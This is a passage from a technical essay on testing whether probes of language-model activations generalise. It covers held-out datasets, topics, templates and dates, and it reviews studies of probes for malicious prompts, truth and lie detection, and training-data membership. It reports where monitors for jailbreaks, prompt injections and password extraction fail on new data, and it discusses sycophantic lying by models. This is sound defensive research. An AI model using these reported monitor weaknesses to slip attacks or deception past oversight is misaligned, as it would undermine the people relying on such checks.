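If translation changes the truth of 5% of statements, even a perfect probe scores 0.95 against the original labels. This may explain part of the drop that Haller and colleagues found after translation, though they give no error rate for the translations. Typing errors can have the same effect when they alter a name or number. Errors near the last token may matter more because the probe uses the activation at that token.

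Checking a sample by hand reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, paraphrased its prompts to check whether the results depended on wording. The researchers inspected 50 paraphrases and found no change of meaning. If those 50 were a random sample, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% at a 95% confidence level. Automatic filters take less work but make their own errors. *OpenSafeIntent* uses a language model to classify the intent of each prompt and discards sets that still fail after revision. *PSF-Med* selects cases for closer study partly by how similar the text embeddings of two questions are. That method would be risky for testing a truth probe, because a sentence and its negation can have very similar embeddings.

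Perplexity is only an approximate measure of familiarity. Haller and colleagues checked it by counting how often six-token sequences from each statement appear in OLMo's public training data. Across 12 versions of the True-False dataset, the correlation between perplexity and these counts was −0.69, so they agree broadly but not closely. AUC also declined as statements became less familiar by this count. Neither measure distinguishes an unusual statement from one so garbled that a person would struggle to read it. The researchers acknowledge that natural paraphrases would be a better test, but say it is hard to automatically generate ones that keep the meaning and are unfamiliar enough.

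A probe that is robust to the rewrites an experimenter has tried may not be robust to others, as *When Protection Overrides Consequences* points out about its own results. Most rewrites keep the subject matter of the original dataset, so a probe that recognises harmful prompts by the topics in that dataset could pass every paraphrase test and still miss a harmful request on a new topic.

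## Holding out whole sources and topics

To test a probe on new subject matter, an experimenter keeps every example from one source or topic out of the training data and scores the probe on those examples alone. Researchers who run this test often find a large drop in the probe's score, sometimes to chance, but it is harder to work out what caused the drop.

### What a random split measures

If a cue agrees with the label in 95% of the data, it will also agree in about 95% of both the training set and the test set after a random split, so a probe that relies on the cue will score well on both. In the earlier two-coordinate example, such a probe was right 99.9% of the time when the cue kept its relation to the label, but only 50.2% when the cue was random. A random split can only estimate the first figure, and a larger test set only makes that estimate more precise.

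Cross-validation, which divides the examples into several parts and tests on each in turn, has the same limitation. A source is new to the probe only if all its examples happen to fall into the same part. For a source with ten examples, the probability that all ten land in a given fifth of the data is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, measured the resulting error on seven language tasks, two of which were probing tasks on BERT. They compared random splits with two harder ways of dividing the same corpus. One put the longest sentences, about a tenth of the data, in the test set. The other, which they call adversarial, picked an example at random and used its nearest neighbours as the test set. Finally, they tested on new samples from similar sources. Their scores give the share of a guessing baseline's errors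 that the system removes:

r = (p − p_b) / (1 − p_b)

Here p is the system's accuracy and p_b is the baseline's.

| Probing task | Random split | Longest sentences | Adversarial split | New books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word classification | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting two swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |

Assuming guessing is right half the time on the second task, the probe's accuracy fell from about 90% on the random split to 73% on new books. Random splits overstated performance on new samples in all seven tasks. They could also rank systems wrongly. For example, removing the last layer of a part-of-speech tagger lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised its score on new articles from 0.927 to 0.930.

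Even the harder splits overestimated performance on new data in about half the tasks, so dividing one corpus carefully doesn't replace collecting a second. The drop on swapped words may be unusually large, though, because the new books came from Project Gutenberg, which mainly collects older works, and they may differ from the training books more than new data normally would.

### Leave-one-dataset-out as a procedure

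When several datasets claim to test the same concept, each can serve as the new sample for the others. The experimenter has to choose the layer, readout position, regularisation strength and threshold without looking at the test dataset, which requires a second loop inside the first:

1. Set aside one dataset. Use nothing from it in steps 2 to 4, including the averages and standard deviations for standardising activations.
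2. For each combination of layer, position and regularisation strength, train a probe on all but one of the remaining datasets and score it on the one left out. Repeat until each remaining dataset has had its turn.
3. Keep the combination with the best average score, and use its scores from step 2 to set the threshold, for example so that 1% of negatives exceed it.
4. Train a final probe on all the remaining datasets with that combination.
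5. Score the final probe once on the dataset set aside in step 1, then start again with the next dataset.

The inner loop requires training many probes. With 17 datasets, seven combinations of layer and position, and eight regularisation strengths, the total is 17 × (16 × 56 + 1) = 15,249. Dividing the remaining 16 datasets into four groups and leaving out one group at a time in step 2 reduces this to 3,825. Linear probes train quickly enough for either to be feasible.

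The experimenter should also remove texts that occur in more than one dataset. If a prompt appears in two datasets, holding out one dataset leaves a copy of the prompt in the training data.

### Eighteen datasets of malicious prompts

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied the outer loop to probes for malicious prompts. The study combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some of the malicious prompts are plain requests for harmful content, and some are attempts to extract a password from the model. Others are jailbreaks, which use role play or similar tricks to get around a model's safety training, or prompt injections, which hide instructions in an email or document that the model is processing. Fomin merged two password datasets that had the same system prompt, leaving 17 datasets for the evaluation.

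The probe for Llama-3.1-8B was a logistic regression on the final layer's activation at the end of the user's message. Its AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide. When each dataset was held out of training in turn, the AUC fell to 0.912. The share of malicious–benign pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% in cross-validation to 8.8% on held-out datasets.

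| Model | Cross-validated AUC | Held-out AUC | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

The two scores for Qwen-3.5-2B actually differ by 16.9 points, which rounding doesn't explain. The four models have almost identical cross-validation scores, but their held-out scores differ by up to nine points.

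The averages conceal much larger differences between datasets. These are the held-out accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B at a threshold of 0.5:

| Held-out dataset | Contents | Malicious | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in tool results | 100% | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 100% | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 100% | 79.4% |
| LLMail | Instructions hidden in emails | 100% | 71.4% |
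| Yanismiraoui | Multilingual jailbreaks | 100% | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with context | 100% | 42.8% |
| BIPIA | Instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 95% | 63.1% |
| WildJailbreak | Role-play jailbreaks | 91% | 78.6% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and injections | 50% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role play | 40% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | Overridden instructions, political bias | 37% | 77.7% |
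| SafeGuard | Manipulated context | 30% | 96.7% |
| Enron | Office emails | 0% | 82.6% |
| 10k Prompts | Varied prompts | 0% | 92.4% |
| SoftAge | Prompt-writing tasks | 0% | 95.1% |
| OpenOrca | Instructions | 0% | 98.0% |
| Dolly | Instructions | 0% | 99.6% |

On the six datasets with official test sets, the probe lost between 1.2 points (SafeGuard) and 25.4 points (Jayavibhav) when it had no training data from the same source. The results also depended on the model. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while the one for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

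For a monitor with a strict limit on false alarms, the held-out results are worse than the AUC suggests. At a threshold that flags 0.4% of benign prompts, the Llama probe detected 46% of harmful requests, 20% of jailbreaks and 12% of attempts to extract a password.

### How far the gap measures reliance on surface cues

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, and they supply 61% of the prompts. Based on the sizes and proportions that Fomin lists, a rule that ignores the prompt and gives the majority label of its dataset would be right about 90% of the time. On a random split, a probe could therefore achieve most of its score by recognising which dataset each prompt comes from.

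The dataset is easy to identify from the activations. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset, and it was right 89.1% of the time from the final layer's activations, compared with 14% for always naming the largest dataset. Its accuracy was 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at layer 27. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few active units, called features. This one has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active for a typical token.

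These results show that a probe could use the source of a prompt, but they don't show how much of the gap comes from doing so. Datasets with only one class also make the held-out test harsher than it appears. Enron supplies 10,000 harmless emails, and LLMail about 10,000 that contain attacks. A probe trained on all the datasets sees both kinds, but when Enron is held out, most of the emails left in training contain attacks, so the probe learns to associate emails with attacks. This may be why it flagged 17% of Enron's emails.

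Fomin checked whether single-class datasets explain the gap by looking only at datasets with both classes. Without BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, accuracy still dropped by an average of 12.5 points, so single-class datasets do not fully explain the gap. With BIPIA, the average drop was 41.1 points. The probes in the table average 74% accuracy on those six datasets, so their average drop could not exceed 26 points. The 41.1-point figure presumably comes from probes trained only on the datasets with both classes.

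Another weakness of the pooled AUC of 0.912 is that it compares scores from 17 different probes, and a high score for one probe may not be high for another. Suppose one probe gives an attack 0.3 and a harmless prompt 0.1, while another gives an attack 0.9 and a harmless prompt 0.5. Each probe ranks its own pair correctly, but the pooled AUC is 0.75 because the first attack scores below the second harmless prompt. The best threshold for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so this effect probably accounts for part of the gap. It can't account for all of it, since the AUC within one dataset, BIPIA, was only 0.655.

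The choice of layer causes an error in the other direction. For the comparison of four models, Fomin picked each model's layer and position by held-out accuracy, without the inner loop, which makes the held-out scores somewhat too high and the gaps too small. Duplicate prompts have the same effect. Of all the prompts, 10.5% occur in more than one dataset, all of them benign, so the probe had already been trained on some of the "new" harmless prompts.

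Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and the paper also reports that the probe beats several rival detectors on prompt injections. That comparison deserves more suspicion than the gap, because the gap makes the probe look worse. The code and datasets are public, so others can check both results.

### Features that lose their weight

To find out which features depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared each SAE feature's weight in the full probe with its weight when one dataset is missing. The retention score of feature j is the smallest ratio over all datasets i:

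r_j = min_i w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j

A feature's retention is 1 if its weight never changes and negative if its weight changes sign when some dataset is left out. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B.

These rates depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, the share is 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. It also grows with the number of features examined, from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200. The lowest ratio also tends to fall as the number of datasets rises, so rates from collections of different sizes are not comparable.

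Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a surface cue. Suppose a feature responds to malicious instructions in a tool's output, and only InjecAgent contains such attacks. The feature may be perfectly selective for the concept, but its weight will fall sharply when InjecAgent is held out because it doesn't help the probe classify examples from the other datasets. Weight can also move between features that carry nearly the same information, without changing what the probe detects.

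Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they would have looked like good features in a simple comparison of activity between the classes. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight without Jayavibhav. But the count of six is as sensitive to the choice of threshold as the other counts. It rises to 11 with a ratio of 1.0 and falls to one with a ratio of 2.0.

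When Fomin removed the flagged features from the probe, the average AUC on held-out mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, so other features evidently compensated for the loss. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap, and the retention score is best used to find features to inspect.

### Seven fixes that didn't work

Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, one on Gemma-3-27B and the rest on Llama-3.1-8B.

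| Remedy | Change in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training against a classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Removing the 16 directions that best predict the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Weighting examples by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 points |
| Weighting examples by 1 / √dataset size | −0.5 points |
| Giving each attack category equal weight | −0.8 points |
| Balancing malicious and benign examples | 0.0 or −0.1 points |
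| Removing 22 flagged SAE features (Gemma) | +0.7 points |

Unsurprisingly, the reweighting methods failed. They change how much each example counts, but they cannot add harmless examples in the style of a dataset that contains only attacks.

Removing the directions that predict the dataset failed because it also removed some of the concept, as Kumar and colleagues' work on concept removal would suggest. If one dataset contains only harmful requests and another only harmless ones, a classifier trained to name the dataset will use harm to tell them apart. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed the average by only 0.02 points. About 9% of the squared length of the malicious-prompt probe lay in the 16 dataset-predicting directions, compared with 0.4% expected by chance.

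The tuning was not exhaustive, especially for the adversarial method, whose results varied between random starts. A better method may exist, but it would have to separate source from intent in data where the two largely coincide.

### Holding out topics

A single source can still provide a stricter test if its texts cover several topics. In *Dive into the Chasm*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024) used 25,492 arguments about eight topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy. They trained linear probes for four tasks, once with the same topics in training and test data and once with different topics. They kept the two set-ups otherwise matched and averaged the results over three topic splits and three random seeds.

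When probes were tested on new topics instead of ones shared with the training data, their F1 fell by an average across eight language models of 0.5 points for parts of speech, 1.2 for grammatical dependencies, 4.5 for named entities and 11.0 for stance, which is whether an argument supports or opposes its topic. The drop was larger for labels that depend more on meaning. Part of the loss on named entities comes from new vocabulary, since 49% of the test entities had not occurred in training when the topics were new, compared with 35% when they were shared.

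Four larger models all beat ALBERT, a small one, on familiar topics, but only the one trained on deduplicated text also beat it on new topics. The table shows three of them:

| Stance, macro F1 | Same topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT (12 million parameters) | 54.8 | 45.9 |
| Pythia (12 billion) | 65.2 | 41.6 |
| Pythia, trained on deduplicated text | 66.1 | 50.4 |
| Llama-2 (13 billion) | 66.8 | 44.2 |

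Llama-2 beats ALBERT by 12 points on familiar topics but is slightly behind on new ones. A plausible reason is that richer activations let the probe learn which arguments go with which side of each debate. That knowledge doesn't help with a new debate, where an appeal to public safety, for instance, may support the opposite side. Waldis and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their results come from models that are now old.

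In the first topic hold-out for truth probes, Azaria and Mitchell (*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, 2023) trained classifiers on a model's activations for statements on several subjects, then tested them on a subject they had not seen. The classifiers worked well above chance. Levinstein and Herrmann's later probes also did well on scientific facts, a subject absent from their training data, as long as the statements contained no negation.

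A topic hold-out removes only the cues that vary by topic. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) explains that the false statements for five of the six topics were made by replacing part of a true statement. Any trace of that procedure, such as an improbable combination of words, is present in all five, so a probe that learns it from statements about cities can also use it on statements about animals. This may be why the probes passed the topic test but failed on negated statements, where the same cues no longer indicated the right answer.

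Many datasets record neither topics nor sources, so Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, grouped posts by their activations in a model trained to detect hate speech, then held out whole groups. On Reddit posts, four models scored an F1 of about 82% for hate speech on random splits, but mostly between 0% and 25% when the held-out groups lay far from the rest. No shared surface property of the held-out posts explained the difficulty. The researchers consider these splits an approximate worst case, so the scores do not estimate performance on the next batch of posts.

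### Whether a truth direction transfers between tasks

Papers make conflicting claims about whether probes that transfer to new topics also transfer to new tasks. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. They used seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed between those and biology or mathematics. Probes trained on six datasets also performed substantially worse on the seventh, so a more varied training set did not solve the problem.

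The researchers attribute the failures to geometry, since most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. They call these pairs nearly orthogonal, which is too strong. Two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of their main model typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a value of 0.3 indicates a good deal of shared direction. Cosine similarity also correlated only moderately with transfer (0.59).

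Nearly orthogonal directions can transfer. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) calibrated directions for correct answers on three question sets in five models. No pair within a model had a cosine above 0.31, and most were below 0.17. But using the direction from a set of science questions to choose answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, improved accuracy by 12.9 points for a Gemma model, 8.6 for a Llama model and 4.8 for a Qwen model. In some other cases, using a direction from a different question set hurt performance.

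Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, explain why cosine similarity can mislead. Activations vary mainly along a small number of directions, fewer than 100 out of 8,192 in their data. Two probes may differ in thousands of other directions without this affecting any score. They therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

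cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It predicted AUC on new domains almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity). The close fit is partly expected, because w_B comes from a probe trained on the test domain. If that probe is nearly always right, any probe whose scores correlate with its scores will do well too. The measure can explain failures after the fact, but using it to predict them requires labels for the new domain.

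Ying and colleagues found much better transfer than Azizian and colleagues did. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked on the others but failed (AUC near 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each, including sycophancy.

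The two groups draw opposite conclusions partly because they set different requirements for a general direction. Ying and colleagues count the success of joint training as evidence that such a direction exists, but the joint probe was trained on examples from every domain it was tested on. Suppose direction a separates true from false only in one domain, and direction b only in another. A probe with w = a + b then works in both, although the domains share no such direction, and there is no reason to expect it to work in a third. Azizian and colleagues found something similar, in that joint training performed about as well as adding up the separately trained probes.

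The transfer among the five kinds of statement is better evidence of a shared direction, because each of those probes was trained on only one kind. However, the language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote the statements for four of the five kinds, so they may share traces of its style. The researchers also chose the layer by how well probes transferred between these same datasets. Azizian and colleagues instead probed for whether an answer the model had just produced was correct, which may depend more on the task.

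Both views lead to a similar practical conclusion for someone building a monitor, which is that training on a single domain doesn't determine which of several truth directions a probe finds. After removing the directions common to all domains, Ying and colleagues still found directions that were accurate in one domain and near chance in the others. A probe trained only on that domain may use them.

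Training lie detectors on on-policy data, meaning text that the model wrote itself, is not enough to make them work as well on new kinds of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, after some researchers suspected that off-policy training data caused the failures. They collected lies that open models told of their own accord under pressure, in 12 settings, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. These detectors are whole models, not linear probes. After training on half the types of lie, the AUC was 0.95 on those types and 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half. Detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike, for example from denying an ability to draw with text characters to deliberately playing bad chess.

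### When the held-out result misleads

A probe may do well on a new dataset because the dataset contains the same shortcut as the old one. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in models trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset, to answer questions by selecting words from a passage. They ranked the models by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to where the question's words appear in the passage. They then checked whether accuracy on other datasets gave a similar ranking.

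For TriviaQA, the two rankings agreed well, with a Kendall correlation above 0.8 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). For SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.09. SQuAD's own validation set, at 0.70, would have been better than either for choosing the most robust model. New models trained on the other datasets relied on the same types of shortcut, and for two of those datasets they did so about five times as much as models trained on SQuAD. The study covers fine-tuned models, but the problem isn't specific to them.

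To check for a shared cue, an experimenter can run a text-only baseline through the same leave-one-dataset-out procedure. If a classifier that uses only word counts also works on the held-out dataset, the probe may succeed there because of wording that dataset shares with the training data. The experimenter can also hold out larger groups. In Fomin's data, AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. Holding out both together lowered accuracy on them from 71.1% to 44.6%, whereas holding out all the jailbreaks or all the injections hardly lowered accuracy further.

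That result has a second possible explanation. Without AdvBench and HarmBench, the probe had few plain requests for harmful content to learn from, and "malicious" in the remaining data mostly meant an attempt to manipulate the model. A probe may thus score poorly on new data because the label means something different there, even if the probe learned its original concept well.

In one of Ying and colleagues' datasets, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers label true statements as lies. A probe trained on these labels had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Reversing its output would give about 0.72, so the probe had learned something about literal truth, but its labels had reversed its scores. Whether a true statement under that instruction counts as a lie depends on the definition of lying, which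 can't be settled by probing.

Less obvious differences are common. Züfle and colleagues note that datasets of hate speech define it inconsistently. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels for lies, about a quarter changed. As with faulty paraphrases, if a share q of the labels in each class conflicts with the original definition, even a perfect probe for the original concept has an AUC of only 1 − q. A q of 8.8% would be enough to produce Fomin's AUC of 0.912.

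To separate the two explanations, an experimenter can relabel a sample of the new dataset by the old definition and score the unchanged probe on it again. If the score recovers, the definitions differed, and if it stays low, the probe missed the concept it was trained to detect. Fomin did not do this, but a change of definition is a more plausible explanation for some datasets than for others. A prompt that asks for a stored password is malicious in a different sense from a request for help with a crime. A change of definition seems less likely to explain most of the difference between AdvBench, where the probe caught 91% of harmful requests, and HarmBench, where it caught 43%.

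## Holding out templates and time periods

Texts from a single source can still leak information between training and test data if they share sentence templates or describe the same events. An experimenter can hold out templates or time periods just as one holds out whole datasets. Templates usually share a fixed list of names, so the split has to divide the names as well. When splitting by time, the test period should come after the training period, because a probe in use only has to score texts written after its training data.

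### A grid of templates and entities

Suppose an experimenter writes 40 templates about cities and fills each with the same 50 cities, which gives 2,000 true or false statements. A random split puts 1,600 statements in the training set and 400 in the test set. On average, each template has 40 training statements and 10 test statements. The chance that a given template has no statements in the test set is about 0.8⁵⁰, or one in 70,000, so in practice every template appears in both sets.

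Holding out templates matters if some templates produce more true statements than others. Suppose 90% of the statements are true in half of the templates and 10% in the other half. The classes balance overall, but a probe that uses only the template, and not the city, is right 90% of the time on the random split. On new templates, it is right about half the time.

Balancing true and false statements within each template removes that cue but leaves others. A word can be correlated with "true" in one template and "false" in another, as the number words were in "larger than" and "smaller than". If both templates are in the training data, a probe may learn a separate rule for each. Marks and Tegmark held out a template when they trained probes on one of these two and tested them on the other.

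Holding out 8 templates gives 1,600 training and 400 test statements, but every city is still on both sides. A probe may have learned that statements about certain cities tend to be true. To prevent this as well, the experimenter holds out 8 templates and 10 cities together:

| | 40 training cities | 10 held-out cities |
|---|---|---|
| 32 training templates | 1,280 statements, used for training | 320 statements, discarded |
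| 8 held-out templates | 320 statements, discarded | 80 statements, used for testing |

The 640 discarded statements share either a template or a city with the training data, so they belong in neither set, but they are still useful for diagnosis. If the trained probe does well on new cities in familiar templates but badly on familiar cities in new templates, it depends on the templates.

A test set of 80 statements is small. The experimenter can test on more statements by dividing the templates into five groups of 8 and the cities into five groups of 10, then using each of the 25 combinations in turn as the test set. This requires training 25 probes, but every statement is then in exactly one test set.

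Templates that are almost the same, such as "The city of X is in Y" and "X is a city in Y", should go in the same group. Otherwise a held-out template can be nearly identical to one in the training set.

### Counting templates instead of statements

Statements from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so 50 of them provide much less evidence than 50 unrelated statements. Suppose the experimenter tests on 8 new templates with all 50 cities. The probe's accuracy averages 80%, and its standard deviation across the templates is 15 points. The standard error of the average is

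15 / √8 = 5.3 points

Treating the 400 statements as independent would give a much smaller figure:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 2.0 points

With only 8 templates, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.36 standard errors each way, from about 67% to 93%. Mistakenly treating the 400 statements as independent gives 76% to 84%. The 400 statements estimate accuracy on new templates about as precisely as 57 independent statements would.

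Adding cities would barely reduce the standard error, because most of the variation comes from real differences between templates. With 500 cities instead of 50, the standard error would still be about 5.0 points. Doubling the number of templates to 16 would lower it to 3.8. When two probes are tested on the same templates, the experimenter should compare them template by template, since a template that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

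If the split also holds out cities, the cities are groups too. One way to account for both groupings is to repeatedly resample whole templates and whole cities with replacement, recomputing the accuracy each time.

The same arithmetic applies to held-out datasets. Fomin's 17 held-out accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B average 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 16.4 points, so the standard error is about 4.0 points. Treating the roughly 105,000 prompts as independent would give a standard error of 0.1 points. The 4.0 figure is probably still a little too low, because the 17 probes shared most of their training data.

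### Training on easy examples and testing on hard ones

A new template may be no harder than the old ones. In *Test Harder than You Train*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) chose test examples that were harder than the training examples. They reasoned that a probe that relies on grammatical knowledge in the activations should handle hard cases after training on easy ones, whereas one that relies on shallow features should not.

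They used BERT activations for two tasks: tagging parts of speech, and naming the grammatical relation between two linked words. The probe had one hidden layer of 64 units. They took 1,000 sentences for training and 1,000 for testing, and scored every example for hardness in several ways:

| Hardness score | An example is hard if | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | its sentence is long | both |
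| Arc length | the two linked words are far apart | relations |
| Most frequent tag | the word does not have its usual tag | tagging |
| Tag proportions | the word rarely has this tag, or is new | tagging |
| Speed of learning | classifiers take many updates to get it right | both |
| Loss | trained classifiers give the right label a low probability | both |

For most difficulty scores, the researchers trained a probe on examples below the median and tested it on those in the top quarter. They also trained a control probe on the full training set and tested it on the same hard examples. If both probes do badly, the test examples may be too hard, but if only the probe trained on easy examples does badly, it has failed to generalize to harder ones.

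Sentence length made little difference to tagging. The probe trained on short sentences was usually 1 or 2 points below the control and never more than 3. Long sentences contain many easy words, so sentence length is a poor predictor of how hard a single word is to tag.

Arc length had a much larger effect. After training only on neighbouring words, the probe labelled at most 46% of relations correctly when the words were more than four positions apart. Adding training pairs two positions apart raised this to at most 62%, while the control reached 85%. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore found no evidence on this test that the probe extracts grammatical knowledge. But some relations seldom connect neighbouring words, so the probe may have had too few examples of their labels to learn them, even if the activations contain the relevant information.

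The most-frequent-tag test is closer to a test for a known surface cue. In the easy training set, every word has its usual tag, so a probe can get everything right by memorising one tag per word. On the hard examples, the same rule gives the wrong answer for every familiar word. Accuracy was 23 to 42 points lower than an ordinary probe's on the full test set, compared with 11 to 35 points for the control. Accuracy was lowest in the early layers, which suggests that probes there relied mostly on word identity.

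The two scores based on classifiers' behaviour produced large drops that are hard to interpret. Selecting test examples by loss is partly circular, because it picks examples that similar classifiers already get wrong. With speed of learning, the control did about as well on the "hard" examples as an ordinary probe did on the full test set. The examples were therefore not especially difficult, and the drop came from the lack of similar cases in the training set. Kunz and Kuhlmann recommend arc length and the most frequent tag, because a reader can tell what makes those examples hard.

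They also warn that a failure doesn't prove the knowledge is absent. BERT is small by present standards, but the same design would suit a harm probe on a current model. An experimenter could train the probe on blunt requests and test it on requests with a disguised purpose.

### When the date reveals the label

If the positive examples are older than the negative ones, a probe can separate them by age. This can be a serious problem in research on membership inference, the task of deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers have often used old texts as "members" and texts from after the model's release as "non-members". For example, *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced *WikiMIA*, a test set of Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and after 2023.

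In *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) applied a linear probe to this task. They collected texts that could not have been in the model's training data, labelled a random half as members and fine-tuned a copy of the model on that half. They then trained a logistic regression probe on the copy's activations to distinguish the two halves, and applied it to the original model. On WikiMIA, the probe had an AUC of 0.698 with Pythia-2.8B, compared with 0.655 for the best earlier method they tested. On their own set of paper abstracts, also divided by date, it had an AUC of 0.603 with OpenLLaMA-13B, compared with 0.559.

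Because the halves were random, date could not predict the label during the probe's training, but it could still affect the test score. A model may have learned about an event from 2015 through many other texts, even if its training data did not include the particular Wikipedia page. A probe that detects this knowledge would rank old pages above new ones without detecting membership. Liu and colleagues also chose the layer and the fine-tuning rate on a fifth of each date-split test collection, so the final probe was not entirely independent of the date cue.

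Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, checked how well a classifier could do on such test sets without consulting the model at all. On eight published sets, simple rules and word-count classifiers beat the best reported membership methods. Five of the comparisons are:

| Test set | Measure | Best method using the model | Text only |
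|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Detected at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book extracts) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal arXiv (paper extracts) | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Papers, all earlier months and March 2023 | Detected at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Papers, February and March 2023 | Detected at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

On WikiMIA, checking only whether the latest date in the text was before 2023 detected 52.3% of the members. On BookMIA, the word-count classifier's AUC fell to 0.803 when no author appeared in both its training and test sets. Character names and other author-specific traits therefore helped it, but they don't account for most of its success.

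Even neighbouring months differ in vocabulary. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a file marker from a conference with a March deadline. This allowed detection only slightly better than guessing, which would find 1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Still, narrowing the interval does not completely remove the cue.

These results mean that a good score on WikiMIA is not evidence of membership detection, but like other text-only baselines, they don't prove that the membership methods rely on dates. Liu and colleagues also ran a test without a date cue, on a model whose developers had deliberately added benchmark questions to its training data. The probe's AUC was 0.540 for questions added once and 0.519 for questions added twice. The model may have retained too little from one or two copies for the probe to detect.

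In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tested this with more copies. The developers of the contaminated models had inserted a random part of a benchmark 7 or 50 times and left out the rest, so the inserted and omitted questions did not differ systematically. A classifier using only surface features was right 51% of the time, compared with 86% on WikiMIA. One of four probe comparisons was nominally significant (p = 0.0075), but it was for 7 copies, not 50. Its p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for random variation in the baseline. The test measures how a probe's accuracy changes between layers, so it could miss a signal that is equally strong in every layer.

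Membership does affect a model's outputs in some cases. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. It matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and text quality. A word-count classifier then scored 0.50 on average. The best of 18 membership methods, which use the models' outputs rather than their activations, averaged 0.68. These methods scored much higher on school arithmetic problems than on most other texts, so membership is easier to detect in some texts than the low average suggests.

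A mismatched test set can also make a method look worse than it is. When Shi and colleagues drew the members without matching them, AUC changed by up to 0.42. On a collection of web pages about mathematics, AUC rose by 0.29 for a method based on how predictable the text is, but fell by 0.31 for a method that divides this measure by how far the text can be compressed. The score on a confounded set is therefore not a reliable upper limit, and subtracting a fixed amount for the date cue would not correct it.

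The problem persists in newer test sets. *FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences between members and non-members in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it checked, though the image set LAION-MI was mostly unaffected. But two sets can match on average and still differ in a few unusual examples. Das and colleagues had detected 8.9% of LAION-MI's members from the captions alone, at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the best method that used a model.

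The same baseline is worth running on any probe's dataset if one class is older than the other. For example, harmful prompts from a 2023 collection will mention different products, events and models than harmless prompts from recent traffic.

### Testing on later text

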